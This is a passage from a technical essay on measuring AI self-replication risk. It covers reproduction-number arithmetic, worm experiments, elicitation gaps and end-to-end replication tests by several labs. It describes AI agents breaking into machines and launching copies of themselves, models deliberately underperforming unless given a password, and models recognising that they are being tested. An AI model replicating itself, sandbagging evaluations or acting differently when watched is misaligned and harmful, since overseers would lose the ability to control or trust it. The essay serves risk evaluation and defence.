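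A falling failure rate also doesn't prove that agents recover from their mistakes. Suppose that half of all tasks are easy, with a T₅₀ of four hours, and half are hard, with a T₅₀ of 15 minutes, and that the failure rate is constant within each kind. The agent completes 45 per cent of one-hour tasks, and squaring that figure predicts 20 per cent for two-hour tasks. Its actual success rate is 36 per cent, because almost all its successes at that length are on easy tasks. Ord raised this possibility in a footnote to his first paper. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) states it precisely and argues that repeated runs can separate the two explanations, whereas curves of success against task length cannot.

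### From one attempt to a campaign

Even a small chance of success per attempt can become large if an agent keeps trying. The pass@k formula also applies to complete attempts if they are independent. At 1 in 2,700, the upper bound from the forty failed milestone runs, the chance of at least one success is 10 per cent in 285 attempts and about 52 per cent in 2,000. An agent that needed a day for each attempt would take five and a half years to make 2,000, but a thousand copies could make them in two days.

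If every copy faces the same fixed obstacle, so that either all attempts succeed or none do, the chance of any success after 2,000 attempts is still 1 in 2,700. Copies that divide the possibilities among themselves and never repeat a failed approach may do better than independent attempts, but if no attempt has more than a 1 in 2,700 chance, their combined chance cannot exceed 2,000/2,700, or 74 per cent. This limit no longer holds if copies learn from earlier failures, because later attempts may then have a better chance than the first.

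Copies of one model have the same weights and probably many of the same blind spots, so a thousand copies are likely to explore fewer approaches than a thousand different people. An evaluator with repeated runs can use the success rates on individual targets to estimate how much a campaign would gain. Without repeated runs, the most defensible estimate is a range from the single-attempt figure to the ceiling, with a warning that learning could push the true figure above that range.

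### The reproduction number

One success in a campaign produces one new copy. Sustained spread requires a reproduction number, R, of at least 1, where R is the average number of new working copies that each copy makes before somebody removes it. If a copy makes m attempts before its removal and each succeeds with probability p, then

R = p × m.

Each attempt adds p new copies on average, and these averages can be summed even if the attempts influence one another. If a copy makes 40 attempts, R reaches 1 when p is 1/40, or 2.5 per cent. Above that rate, the spread sustains itself.

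Small differences around this point have large effects. At 2 per cent per attempt, R is 0.8, and one copy produces a population that averages five copies in total, including the first, before dying out. At 3 per cent, R is 1.2, and the tenth generation has about six copies on average. At 5 per cent, R is 2, so each generation is on average twice the size of the last, and the tenth has 1,024 copies. Yet a 5 per cent success rate is below the threshold of one success in ten used in earlier examples. A threshold based on single attempts therefore also has to account for how long copies survive.

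Whether the population of copies grows depends largely on the defenders. If they catch a copy with probability r after each attempt, it makes 1/r attempts on average, so the population grows when p, the probability that an attempt produces a new copy, is greater than r. Evaluators can estimate p from tests of the agent, but they need evidence from hosting companies and security teams to estimate r.

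A reproduction number (R) above 1 doesn't guarantee an outbreak. If each copy makes 40 attempts, each with a 3.75 per cent chance of success, R is 1.5, but a population that starts from one copy still dies out about 41 per cent of the time, because the first few copies may all fail. A population that starts from ten copies dies out only about once in 8,000 cases.

Dependence between attempts can change these odds without changing R. Suppose one copy in ten lands in a poorly defended network and makes 15 new copies, while the other nine make none. R is again 1.5, but a population that starts from one copy now dies out 94 per cent of the time. R also falls as copies use up the easy targets, so a rate measured early in an outbreak will overstate later growth.

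### Stage rates and network spread in the Toronto study

Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, measured both how often each stage succeeded and how far a worm spread across a whole network. A worm is a program that copies itself from machine to machine. They built theirs around a freely available 2025 model that runs on a single graphics processor, and tested it 15 times, for seven days each, in an isolated network of 33 virtual machines.

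The researchers planted at least one flaw in every machine on the network, and none of the machines had antivirus software, an active firewall or tools for detecting intruders.

| Stage | Success rate | Average number of machines per run |
|---|---|---|
| Identified the flaw | 82% of attempts | 31.3 of 33 (95%) |
| Gained administrator control | 44% of attempts | 23.1 of 33 (70%) |
| Launched a working copy | 88% of machines under its control | 20.4 of 33 (62%) |

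Multiplying all three success rates gives 32 per cent, but this counts the first stage twice, because the 44 per cent appears to be a share of all attempts, including those in which the agent never found the flaw. When it did find the flaw, it gained control a little over half the time. The chance that one attempt produces a working copy is about 0.44 × 0.88, or 39 per cent. The paper also gives a misleading figure of 73.8 per cent for the share of the network that the worm took over. The worm took control of 23.1 of the 33 machines, which is 70 per cent. The higher figure is the share of the 31.3 machines on which it had found the flaw.

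The worm copied itself to 62 per cent of the machines, even though only 39 per cent of its attempts produced a copy, because it retried machines after failed attempts. On one machine, it gained control in 11 of 34 attempts (32 per cent). Each run could include at most one such success per machine, so the worm gained control of that machine in 11 of the 15 runs (73 per cent).

Retries helped much less on the hardest machines. The worm gained control of the easiest machine in all 15 attempts, but of the hardest in only 1 of 54. Across all 33 machines, the published counts add up to 337 successes in 996 attempts, or 34 per cent. This is lower than the reported 44 per cent, probably because hard machines attracted more attempts, while Guan and colleagues gave every machine equal weight in at least part of their analysis. If each attempt had a 34 per cent chance of success, 1 success in 54 would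 be practically impossible. Most failures on the hardest machine were therefore due to an obstacle that persisted across attempts, at least for this agent.

Attempts also affected one another. Some failed attempts left a service on the target unresponsive, which may have caused later attempts to fail. Copies shared what they found, including login details, so a success on one machine could give them access to another.

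The study estimates p for this network but not m, because nobody was trying to remove the copies. If we use the pooled 34 per cent, each attempt produces a new copy about 30 per cent of the time, and R exceeds 1 if a copy survives for four attempts. If only one machine in a hundred had such a flaw and the worm had to try them all, the success rate would drop to 0.3 per cent, and a copy would need to survive for about 330 attempts. This second figure is only an illustration, because the experiment was not designed to test how well the worm finds scarce targets.

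The worm's spread was roughly linear at first and slowed as the easy machines ran out. On their project page, Guan and colleagues say the worm took about five days to reach half the network. They say it was slower than traditional worms because each target required hundreds of model calls. They describe their network as a worst case because it had no internal barriers, and they expect even basic barriers to limit the spread substantially.

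In the main experiment, the copies relied on model servers that the researchers provided outside the network, so it did not test whether the worm could supply its own computing power. The researchers tested this separately on the five machines meant to have graphics processors, giving the agent administrator access and asking it to install a copy with its own model server. It succeeded in 68.8 per cent of 32 attempts, compared with 93.8 per cent when the copy could use an existing server. On such machines, roughly 0.34 × 0.69, or 23 per cent, of attempts would therefore produce a fully independent copy.

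A shared discovery can quickly change these rates. In one run, which the researchers excluded from their results, they had accidentally left administrator passwords for the test network among the worm's files. The copies found the passwords, shared them and spread much faster than in other runs. After 80 hours, the researchers shut down every copy except one they had missed, which then spread through the network again.

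## Correcting for weak elicitation

The worm spread much faster in the run where it found the passwords, even though the model was the same as in every other run and only the information available to it had changed. Every step success rate likewise depends on the model's instructions, tools and limits, and a different setup would give a different rate. The elicitation gap is the difference between what a model did in a test and what it could do with better tools, prompting or training.

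A model that fails a task with one setup may still be able to do it with another, whereas a verified success proves that it can do the task at least some of the time. Some of the failures that the AI Security Institute (AISI) saw in RepliBench, such as runs that ended early, may have been due more to the setup than to the model. Leaving aside chance and faulty scoring, a test score is therefore a lower limit on capability, but an argument that a model is unable to do something needs an upper limit. To get closer to one, evaluators can improve the agent until further work stops helping, or they can estimate how much improvement is left and add it to the score.

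Davidson and colleagues collected early evidence on the size of the gap in 2023. They expressed each improvement as the factor by which a developer would have to increase training compute to get the same gain, as Eli and Joel explain in *Forecasting future gains due to post training enhancements*. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* cites research that puts such gains at five to twenty times. METR (2024) instead measured the gap in success rates, on 195 tasks of moderate difficulty. OpenAI's further training of GPT-4 raised its success rate from 5 to 30 per cent. METR then added better prompts, better tools and a second model that picked the best of eight proposed actions. Together these raised the rate to 38 per cent, but the increase was not statistically significant. METR tentatively concluded that a competently trained model is hard to improve dramatically. More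 recent results suggest that the difficulty depends on the model, the task and the kind of improvement.

### Prompts, tools and agent software

An evaluator can measure what the software contributes by changing it while keeping the model and tasks the same. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) does this with five models and three software designs. In the simplest design, the model alternates between thinking and acting. In the second, it writes a full plan before acting. The third divides planning, acting and reviewing among separate roles.

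On the harder of two sets of questions, the best design beat the worst by 28 percentage points for Claude Opus 4.7 and by 6 for GPT-5.5. The 28-point gap excludes runs spoiled by a software defect, and it falls to 14 if those runs count as failures. The simplest design also had somewhat different tools, which may explain part of the gap. Opus 4.7, the strongest Anthropic model in the study, gained more from the structured designs on the harder questions than the weaker Anthropic models did, although Starace had predicted that stronger models would depend less on their software. An evaluator therefore can't assume that a gap measured on one model will be the same or smaller on the next.

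More elaborate agent software doesn't always improve a model's performance. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) compares METR's default software with two commercial coding agents, using Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5. Neither commercial agent outperformed METR's software, despite the work Anthropic and OpenAI have put into them. In METR's 2024 study, two open-source agents did noticeably worse than METR's most basic one with the same model, so a tester can accidentally underestimate a model by choosing a weaker agent.

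The safest approach is to try several designs and keep the best one for each step, but the evaluator then needs to estimate the winner's success rate from a fresh set of runs, because picking the highest score favours lucky results. If two designs both have a true success rate of 30 per cent and the evaluator tries each 20 times, the higher of the two scores will average about 36 per cent.

### Token budgets and repeated attempts

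Most tests stop an agent after a set number of tokens, the pieces of text that a model reads and writes. To see how much this limit affects the score, the evaluator lets every run continue to a very high limit and records how many tokens the agent has used when it first succeeds. The evaluator can then use the same runs to work out what the score would have been at any lower limit.

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) plotted such curves for seven benchmarks. On FrontierMath, a set of expert-level mathematics problems, increasing the budget from the usual 1 million tokens to 10 million raised scores by an average of 11.7 percentage points, though this test used only 12 problems. On SWE-Bench Pro, a software engineering benchmark that already allowed about 16 million tokens, increasing the limit to 30 million added 0.3 points. On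 short cybersecurity challenges, all ten models were still improving at 50 million tokens.

AISI, which ran similar tests alongside the security company Irregular, reports in *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* that models solved about 8 per cent of its cybersecurity tasks only after the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. A run at the higher limit cost about $10 on average, so 100 attempts at one crucial replication step might cost around $1,000.

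A token limit affects long tasks most. AISI's *More compute, more capability* shows that the number of tokens an agent needs rises with the time a skilled person would take. The best models could complete roughly 2-hour cybersecurity tasks 80 per cent of the time with a limit of 2.5 million tokens, and roughly 14-hour tasks at the same rate with a limit of 50 million. One simulated attack on a network would take an expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with a limit below 30 million tokens.

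That is 1.5 million tokens per hour of expert work. At the same rate, a replication step that takes an expert eight hours would need at least 12 million tokens before a failure was good evidence that the model can't do it. This is a rough guide, because the relationship varies a lot between tasks and AISI has tested it only in cybersecurity and software engineering.

Agents also do better if they can correct a wrong answer. McFadyen and colleagues tested this on five benchmarks and found that allowing repeated submissions raised scores by 6 to 17 points. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of difficult academic questions, the gain was much larger when the agent learned whether each answer was correct. A replication test should give such feedback only at steps where a real agent could check its own work and try again.

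Evaluators can also divide a budget among several independent attempts. On Humanity's Last Exam, one long attempt succeeded 42 per cent of the time, while ten attempts sharing the same total budget produced at least one success 61 per cent of the time. On FrontierMath the difference was only 3 points, and three of the newest models did worse with ten short attempts than with one long one. Replication steps are more like the FrontierMath problems because both require the agent to build on its own earlier work. Evaluators should therefore give the agent at least some very long attempts.

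Raising the budget limit doesn't guarantee that an agent will use the extra budget. The 2026 forum post *Knowing is not enough; we must apply* describes experiments in which agents with larger budgets used more resources in total but a smaller share of their budget. Testers should therefore record how much of the budget each failed run used. If most runs stopped with nine tenths of it left, the test was in effect a low-budget one.

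### Fine-tuning and refusals

Evaluators can measure the effect of fine-tuning by training a copy of the model on a few demonstrations and testing it on other tasks of the same kind. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) found that an ordinary Llama model with 8 billion parameters gained 10 percentage points on a set of reasoning questions after training on one demonstration. They chose the stage of training that gave the highest test score, which probably inflated the gain a little.

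Outside evaluators often can't fully measure how much fine-tuning would improve a model's score, because they don't have the weights. In its 2024 study, METR could fine-tune GPT-4 only through a restricted OpenAI service, and it thought full access might have produced substantially stronger results. Evaluators with such limited access should state that their scores don't account for unrestricted fine-tuning.

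Test results alone are enough to bound the effect of refusals. If an agent succeeds in a share s of all attempts and refuses in a share r, its success rate without refusals lies between s and s + r, provided that the outcomes of its other attempts would not have changed. One model in AISI's cybersecurity tests refused in about 30 per cent of attempts, so its success rate without refusals could have been anywhere in a range about 30 points wide.

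Before repeating the attempts with a version of the model trained to refuse less, evaluators should check that it does as well as the original on harmless tasks, because the training may have damaged other abilities. Evaluators can also overcorrect. METR warns in its guide to testing autonomy that treating real failures as spurious will overstate what a model can do.

### Deliberate underperformance

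A model might also fail on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Taylor and colleagues at AISI, FAR.AI and Anthropic held a contest to test whether evaluators could detect it.

A red team prepared five models and trained two of them to do worse on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. It also gave some models odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, to cause false alarms. A blue team then spent 160 person-hours looking for the models trained to underperform. It read transcripts, tried different prompts and used probes, which are simple classifiers that check a model's internal activity for signs of deception.

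The blue team classified only one of the five models correctly. It missed one sandbagger and wrongly accused all three honest models. One of the honest models was just a weak model with extra layers that did nothing, but the blue team found its ordinary mistakes suspicious. Prompting was especially misleading, because random instructions sometimes improved an honest model more than a sandbagging one. The probes correctly pointed to one sandbagger, but they also responded to the double negatives.

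In the second phase, the blue team had another 80 person-hours and was allowed to train the models. It still classified only two of the five correctly, but training on a single correct demonstration reliably removed sandbagging. In the contest and in later analysis, this training restored the full hidden performance of both sandbaggers. It also improved some honest models, so a large gain didn't prove that a model had been sandbagging. One sandbagger gained about 35 points on hacking challenges after the training, although the password raised its score by only 13.

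These false alarms matter much less for estimating a safety margin than for finding out whether a model is deceiving its testers, because the evaluator can use the higher score whatever caused the increase. For replication, the evaluator would fine-tune the model on a demonstration of each step that seems to block it. If no model can do the step, a person has to write the demonstration.

The demonstration has to come from the same kind of task as the one being tested, because training on other tasks helped with the model that underperformed broadly but not with the one that underperformed on a single test. Training the models not to refuse had no effect on the sandbagging in either model, so a low refusal rate doesn't show that a model is performing as well as it can. Taylor and colleagues also caution that a model locked with a password may be easier to unlock than one that underperforms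 in pursuit of its own goals. Both models came from the same Llama model, so the results may not hold for other models.

To fail tests while doing well in real use, a model has to tell the two apart, and current models often can. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i et al., 2026) gave 12 models records of tests and of real use and asked which was which. Each model's chance of rating a random test record as more test-like than a random real one was between 0.76 and 0.89, compared with 0.5 for guessing. Weak elicitation was a problem here too, since using the same questions for every model understated this ability by up to 0.08.

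A model that recognises a test won't necessarily act differently. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites an experiment in which Knecht and colleagues added or removed statements such as "this is a test" in models' reasoning. This had little or no effect on those models' answers. The paper also cites other research in which a similar change altered how often models took covert actions. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), one outside evaluator declined to issue an assessment of a model's alignment because the model seemed to recognise the evaluation.

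Evaluators can run the same replication step twice, once with obvious signs of a simulation and once with as few as possible. If the success rates differ, they should use the higher one. If the rates are the same, the evidence is weaker, because the model may have recognised both versions as tests.

### Improving the agent until the curve flattens

Evaluators can combine these measurements in a single procedure. They first decide how many tokens each attempt may use, how many attempts they will make and how many days they will spend on engineering, so that they are not tempted to stop as soon as the results look reassuring.

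They then set the final test tasks aside and prepare separate development tasks that resemble them. If the final task is to rent a server from one simulated company, the development tasks might use other companies with different forms. The people who improve the agent work only on the development tasks. Otherwise they may fix problems specific to the final tasks and raise the score without making the agent better at replication. In its protocol, AISI also asks researchers to run a baseline and a small pilot study, so that they know what they are comparing the improved agent with.

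Engineers next read transcripts of failed development runs, fix whatever seems to be holding the agent back, and test it again. After each round, they plot the success rate against the total effort so far. When the curve flattens, they run the final tasks and then repeat the exercise with a version of the model that refuses less.

McFadyen and colleagues use a simple test of flatness for token budgets. If y(B) is the success rate in percentage points at budget B, the rate of improvement at the end of the curve is

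g = [y(B) − y(B/2)] / log₁₀ 2.

The result, g, is in points per tenfold increase in tokens, and they call the remaining growth weak if g is below 1. Using the second half of the budget doubles the tokens, and log₁₀ 2 is about 0.3, so growth is weak if that half adds less than about 0.3 points.

With 100 runs, a single late success adds a full percentage point, so the curve counts as flat only if there are no late successes. Even then, by the formula for zero successes, the true late success rate could be as high as 3 per cent, which corresponds to growth of 10 points per tenfold increase. An evaluator who wants to claim that a curve has flattened needs many more runs than most replication tests include.

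The chart's token axis should be logarithmic. AISI found that each doubling of the token budget added about the same amount to success rates on its cybersecurity tasks. On a linear axis, such a curve seems to level off even though it is still rising.

A success curve that stays at zero can pass the flatness test simply because every budget tested was too small for the task. On the 20-hour network attack, the rate of complete successes was zero at every budget up to 30 million tokens, so an evaluator who stopped at 20 million would have seen a flat line. For steps with no successes, the evaluator should compare the budget with the length of the task before drawing any conclusion.

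A real plateau is also specific to the setup that produced it. MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* finds that performance stops rising beyond some number of tokens, and that models with more training score higher at any token budget. A flat token curve is therefore good evidence that more tokens won't help this agent much, but a better browsing tool could still raise its score.

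### A fixed allowance or a retest

Suppose an agent has a 30 per cent chance of succeeding at each of four independent steps. It completes all four in 0.3⁴, or 0.8 per cent, of attempts. If engineers then give it better tools and a larger budget, and its success rate at each step rises to 50 per cent, it completes all four in 0.5⁴, or 6.3 per cent, of attempts.

The success rate rose by a factor of 1.67 at each step, and therefore by 1.67⁴, or almost eight, across the four-step chain. In a chain of eight such steps, the same improvement would multiply the success rate by about 60. The threshold for concern is one success in ten. The first estimate was below it by a factor of 12, and the second is below it by a factor of only 1.6. A success rate of about 56 per cent at each step would reach the threshold.

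An evaluator without time for this work could add a fixed allowance to the original scores. METR's example protocol recommended adding a safety margin of this kind in 2024, to cover gains that the developer or somebody else might make later. The size of the allowance can decide the result:

| Correction | Success rate at each step | Success rate for the chain |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 0.8% |
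| Allowance of 6 points, the largest effect of software on GPT-5.5 in Starace's study | 36% | 1.7% |
| Retest with better tools and a larger budget | 50% | 6.3% |
| Allowance of 28 points, the largest effect on Claude Opus 4.7 | 58% | 11.3% |

Both allowances come from measurements in the same study, but one leaves the agent far below the threshold and the other puts it above. Adding the same allowance to every step also gives odd results. If an agent's success rates are 95, 90, 80 and 10 per cent, adding 20 points makes success certain at the first three steps and triples the rate at the fourth. Multiplying the odds of success at each step by a fixed factor avoids rates above 100 per cent, but the evaluator still has to guess the factor.

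Retesting with better elicitation measures the gain that an allowance only guesses at, and can show which steps really were obstacles. If an agent with good image tools still fails an identity check in all 100 attempts, that is evidence that the check is a real obstacle, which an allowance could not provide. But retesting takes time, and a gain can be hard to detect in a small sample. With 20 attempts at each step, an increase from 6 successes to 10 on one step could easily be chance. An increase from 24 successes to 40 in the 80 attempts across all four steps would be much harder to explain by chance.

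Evaluators should retest with the best methods available and add an allowance only for improvements they expect before the next test, since a retest cannot include tools that don't exist yet. For example, METR's finding that GPT-5 was unlikely to pose a risk of rogue replication also covered further incremental development of similar models. Adding an allowance for better software that was already used in the retest would count the same gain twice.

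### How much elicitation is enough

Some of this work may overstate what the model could do alone. Engineers contribute some of their own ability when they spend weeks adjusting prompts, write a demonstration of each step and tell the agent when it is wrong. Autonomous replication excludes human help, so the 6.3 per cent in the example might describe the agent together with its engineers, while 0.8 per cent describes the agent by itself.

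This objection is right about help during an attempt. If a tester tells the agent that its copy doesn't work, and the agent could not have found this out alone, the success shouldn't count. The objection is much weaker against help given before the attempt. Somebody can improve the tools, train the model and remove its refusals, then start the agent and leave it alone. Every copy the agent makes after that is still autonomous, and the agent can pass the improvements on to its copies.

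The right level of elicitation therefore depends on who could improve the agent after its release. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) recommends an effort comparable to that of a motivated bad actor, and regards more than this as probably too conservative. It admits that there is no clear stopping point, because someone can always find another way to improve a model. But different people have very different access:

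| Who could improve the agent | What they can change | Suitable test |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody, because the agent is acting on its own | Only what the agent can build or find itself | The agent as released, with a large token budget |
| Users of a model on the developer's servers | Prompts, tools and token budget | The best available agent software, with the released safeguards in place |
| Customers with access to fine-tuning | The above, plus limited training | Training on demonstrations through the same service |
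| Anyone who has the weights | Everything, including refusals | Full fine-tuning and a version that doesn't refuse |

A developer that keeps its weights private might choose the second or third row, but only if it can show that theft is unlikely. If it publishes the weights, the last row applies. The test must then also allow for years of improvement in elicitation by outsiders, because the developer can't withdraw the model when someone finds a better method.

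Whichever row applies, the evaluator should report the score before and after elicitation and describe the work done in between. A reader learns much more from "0.8 per cent as released, and 6.3 per cent after three weeks of engineering with 50 million tokens per attempt" than from either number alone. Reporting the result this way also expresses part of the margin in terms of effort, because it shows how far three weeks of work moved the agent towards the threshold.

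## Checking the estimate against end-to-end tests

An estimate such as 6.3 per cent comes from multiplying success rates that the evaluator measured separately for each step. An end-to-end test checks the estimate directly, because the agent has to complete the whole chain itself, by whatever route it finds.

A few successes can refute a low estimate. Suppose component tests put an agent's chance of completing a chain at no more than 1 in 2,700, but another team then runs the chain 36 times and the agent succeeds twice. If the bound were right, two or more successes would occur in only about one in 12,000 such sets of 36 runs, so the bound no longer holds for that agent. The agent may have used a route missing from the task chain, the prepared starting states may have been harder than real ones, or the second team may have elicited more capability from the model.

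Failures are much less informative. By the formula for zero successes, an agent that fails all 47 end-to-end runs may still have a true success rate of up to 6.2 per cent, so the test does little to confirm a bound of 1 in 2,700.

When the estimate from component tasks and the end-to-end success rate disagree, an evaluator making an inability argument should normally use the higher figure. A verified end-to-end success proves that the agent can complete the chain as tested, even if the component estimate was low. If the end-to-end rate is lower, the agent may have all the separate abilities but lose track of the task between steps, which better software might fix.

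### Easy tests and the obstacles they remove

The end-to-end tests of replication so far have all left out some real obstacles, if only because the researchers chose the targets. It helps to split the agent's chance of replicating into two factors:

P(chain) = a × b.

Here, a is the chance that the agent completes the steps the test kept, and b is the chance that it gets past the obstacles the test removed, given that it completes those steps. An end-to-end test measures a and provides no evidence about b.

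In an invented case, component tasks put a at 0.1 per cent and security specialists put b at 1 per cent, so the agent would replicate once in 100,000 attempts. If an end-to-end test then shows that a is 80 per cent, the estimate rises 800-fold to 1 in 125, still well below a threshold of one success in ten. The test eliminates a safety margin that depended on a but leaves one that depended on b almost intact.

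An easy test is more useful when the agent fails it. Since b cannot exceed 1, an agent's chance of completing the real chain cannot exceed a. This holds only if the test is easier than reality in every respect and allows the same number of tries. A test that makes the agent install a very large model when a small one would do, or that stops the agent too early, is harder than reality in that respect.

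The earliest tests removed almost every obstacle. In a December 2024 study described in Live Science's *AI can now replicate itself*, researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai gave a Llama model and a Qwen model tools for operating a computer, told them to replicate, and counted a separate, working copy as success. In ten trials each, one model produced a copy five times and the other nine times. The agents handled some unexpected problems, for example by stopping programs that conflicted with the copy or restarting the machine to clear a hardware error, but they did not have to break into another computer. In a second Fudan study, from 2025, the smaller Qwen2.5-32B succeeded 70 per cent of the time, and Air and colleagues note that it had direct access to the target from the start.

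These successes are consistent with the failures in RepliBench, because the Fudan researchers supplied hardware and access that an agent must obtain itself in RepliBench.

### Palisade's break-in tests

In Palisade's tests, published in May 2026, the agent had to break into another machine before it could copy anything there. Each target ran a web application that Air and colleagues had built with one easy flaw from one of four classes common in real software. The application also held login details for the machine it ran on. Real applications rarely expose these, so a real attacker would usually have more work to do at this point. The targets had no defences, not even a limit on repeated requests, and the prompt gave the agent their address.

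The table shows how many runs reached each stage on the first target. The Qwen models copied themselves, while the Claude and GPT models installed Qwen3.5-122B-A10B.

| Model | All runs | Runs without a refusal | Gained control | Copied the model | Started it | Copy answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 36 | 36 | 36 | 8 | 4 | 2 (6%) |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 50 | 47 | 45 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
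| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 43 | 37 | 37 | 32 | 26 | 6 (16%) |
| GPT-5.1 (November 2025) | 127 | 85 | 77 | 22 | 1 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 40 | 36 | 35 | 35 | 34 | 29 (81%) |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 82 | 36 | 34 | 29 | 12 | 12 (33%) |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 124 | 47 | 30 | 9 | 9 | 9 (19%) |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 31 | 31 | 25 | 4 | 4 | 4 (13%) |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 59 | 48 | 28 | 27 | 16 | 16 (33%) |

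The percentages exclude runs in which the model refused. The rise from Claude Opus 4 to Opus 4.6 is far too large to be chance, since the 95 per cent ranges are roughly 2 to 18 per cent for Opus 4 and 65 to 90 per cent for Opus 4.6. GPT-5.4's rate is less certain because the model refused in 46 of its 82 runs. If it had attempted all 82, its success rate could have been anywhere from 15 to 71 per cent, before allowing for chance.

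In 2025, these agents got stuck after breaking in. Claude Opus 4 took control of the target every time, but it copied the model across in only 8 of 36 runs and got a working copy in 2. GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 failed at about the same point. UK AISI's component tests had shown the same weakness, with models struggling to install themselves on new machines. An evaluator who relied on those tests in mid-2025 would have correctly identified the weak step. But Opus 4.6, released nine months after Opus 4, copied the model in all 35 runs in which it had control and produced a working copy in 29 of them.

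Two of the models reached 33 per cent in different ways. GPT-5.4 nearly always broke in, but it could start the model in only 12 of the 29 runs where it had copied the files. Qwen3.6-27B broke in less often, and produced a working copy in 16 of the 28 runs where it broke in. Air and colleagues say that the Qwen model "matches" GPT-5.4, but Qwen had an easier installation. It was copying itself, a model that runs on one processor, while GPT-5.4 had to install a model of about 119 gigabytes that needs two processors, both more powerful. An evaluator should compare the two models' results at each stage as well as their totals.

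The table cannot show whether multiplying component scores would have predicted these results. Each stage's rate comes from the same runs as the final result, so the product of the rates has to match that result. Checking the method would require both milestone tests that start from prepared states and a separate set of complete runs.

The rates for the Qwen models probably underestimate what those models could do. Air and colleagues did not tune the prompts or software for any of them, and did not train any model for the task. In runs that reached the second agent, which does the copying, they attribute most failures to a full context window (the amount of text a model can work with at once) or to transfers that timed out, rather than to a lack of ability.

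Repeating the process was harder. Qwen3.5-122B-A10B produced a working copy on a second target in 10 of 114 runs and on a third in 6 of the 94 runs without a refusal. Multiplying these rates by its first-target rate gives about a 1 in 930 chance of succeeding on all three in a row with one try at each. The chain that Palisade ran across three continents used Qwen3.6-27B. If that model succeeded a third of the time at every machine, it would complete such a chain about once in 27 attempts. One completed chain shows that three successive copies are possible, but not how often to expect them.

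### The spread simulator

Air and colleagues also published a simulator of how far copies might spread. The user sets the number of targets, the network speed, the duration and the success rate. The Decoder explains that the simulator assumes agents hack and spread as effectively as they did in the test. The website Live in the Future reports that under the most favourable conditions, Claude Opus 4.6 produces 13,000 copies in 12 hours, and that Palisade calls this an upper bound, not a realistic forecast.

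A short calculation comes out at the same figure. Each replication took 30 to 60 minutes, so assume 45. If every copy makes one attempt per round and succeeds 81 per cent of the time, the population grows by a factor of 1.81 per round. Twelve hours contain 16 rounds, and

1.81¹⁶ ≈ 13,000.

This assumes that every copy always has another prepared target, that nobody removes any copies, and that each copy is as capable as Opus 4.6. In the experiment, though, Opus installed Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, which succeeds only 19 per cent of the time. If one Opus agent keeps making Qwen copies, and these also make copies at their own rate, the total after 12 hours is about 65. If the Qwen copies launch a further agent in only 6 per cent of attempts, as in the stricter version of the test, the total is about 21.

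The figure of 13,000 therefore applies to a future open model that is as good at this task as Opus 4.6. Such a model is a reasonable concern, and Air and colleagues included the Claude and GPT models partly to estimate how well open models might do once they catch up. But an evaluator should not use the figure to calculate a safety margin for any of the models tested.

### Anthropic's household devices

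Palisade's copies needed data-centre processors, which few servers on the open internet have. In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, published on 12 October 2026, Zhou and Freeman of Anthropic's Frontier Red Team investigated whether a replicator could use cheap devices such as television boxes and smart ovens instead. They tested the parts of the process on different equipment, and no experiment combined them all.

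In one experiment, Qwen3.5-9B had to set up software to run a model on nine types of unfamiliar hardware, and it succeeded on eight. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers* describes another, in which the team split Google's Gemma4-26B-A4B across 15 Android television boxes costing about $55 each. The model ran, but the fifteen boxes together produced 0.39 tokens per second, or about 1,400 an hour.

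The end-to-end test ran on eight emulated Android devices in Google's cloud. An agent starting on one device had to reach the others through a connection the researchers had left open, transfer the files, start a model on each device and continue from there. GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, reached all eight devices in four of five trials and seven in the other. Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic Issues Warning Over Self-Replicating AI* (2026) quotes Anthropic as calling the open connection an "upper bound on real-world success". Five trials are also too few for a precise estimate, since four successes out of five are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 28 to 99 per cent.

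GLM-5.2 has 744 billion parameters and takes up more than a terabyte, so it could not run on any of the devices it reached. It ran on a separate server and installed the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B on each device. As when Claude installed Qwen, this was not strictly replication. The copies also could not continue alone, since switching off the server running GLM-5.2 would have stopped the spread. Zhou and Freeman warn that a replicator on household devices would have no central point to shut off, but the version that worked had one. Palisade's Qwen copies each had everything they needed to continue without a central server.

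Models small enough for such devices did many of the steps but did not complete the whole sequence. According to Tom's Hardware, no other open model in the test finished unless GLM-5.2 directed it, and the small models could not usefully ask a larger model for help even when they had the means to. Multiplying their scores on separate steps would probably have overestimated their chance of finishing the sequence, as with the web agents that Furuta and colleagues tested. For now, the small models' safety margin comes partly from their difficulty in combining steps. Zhou and Freeman expect this to be short-lived, and project that small models will match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026.

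One result suggests that copies might close some of the gap themselves. When each generation of Qwen3.5-9B could read notes left by its predecessors, its success rate rose from 45 to 84 per cent over five generations, according to Digital Trends' *Anthropic warns of imminent self-replicating AI*. Centrum.cz's *Umělá inteligence jako domácí virus*, a Czech account of the study, gives the final rate as 61 to 84 per cent and says it applies only to setting up the model on a device, one step of the chain. If the other steps stayed the same, the whole chain would succeed 1.4 to 1.9 times as often.

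This changes the estimate only modestly, but it is a larger problem for the bounds on long campaigns, which assume that an agent never does better than it did in the tests. Tests that use only fresh agents measure only the first generation, so evaluators should also run some tests in which agents have the notes that earlier agents left.

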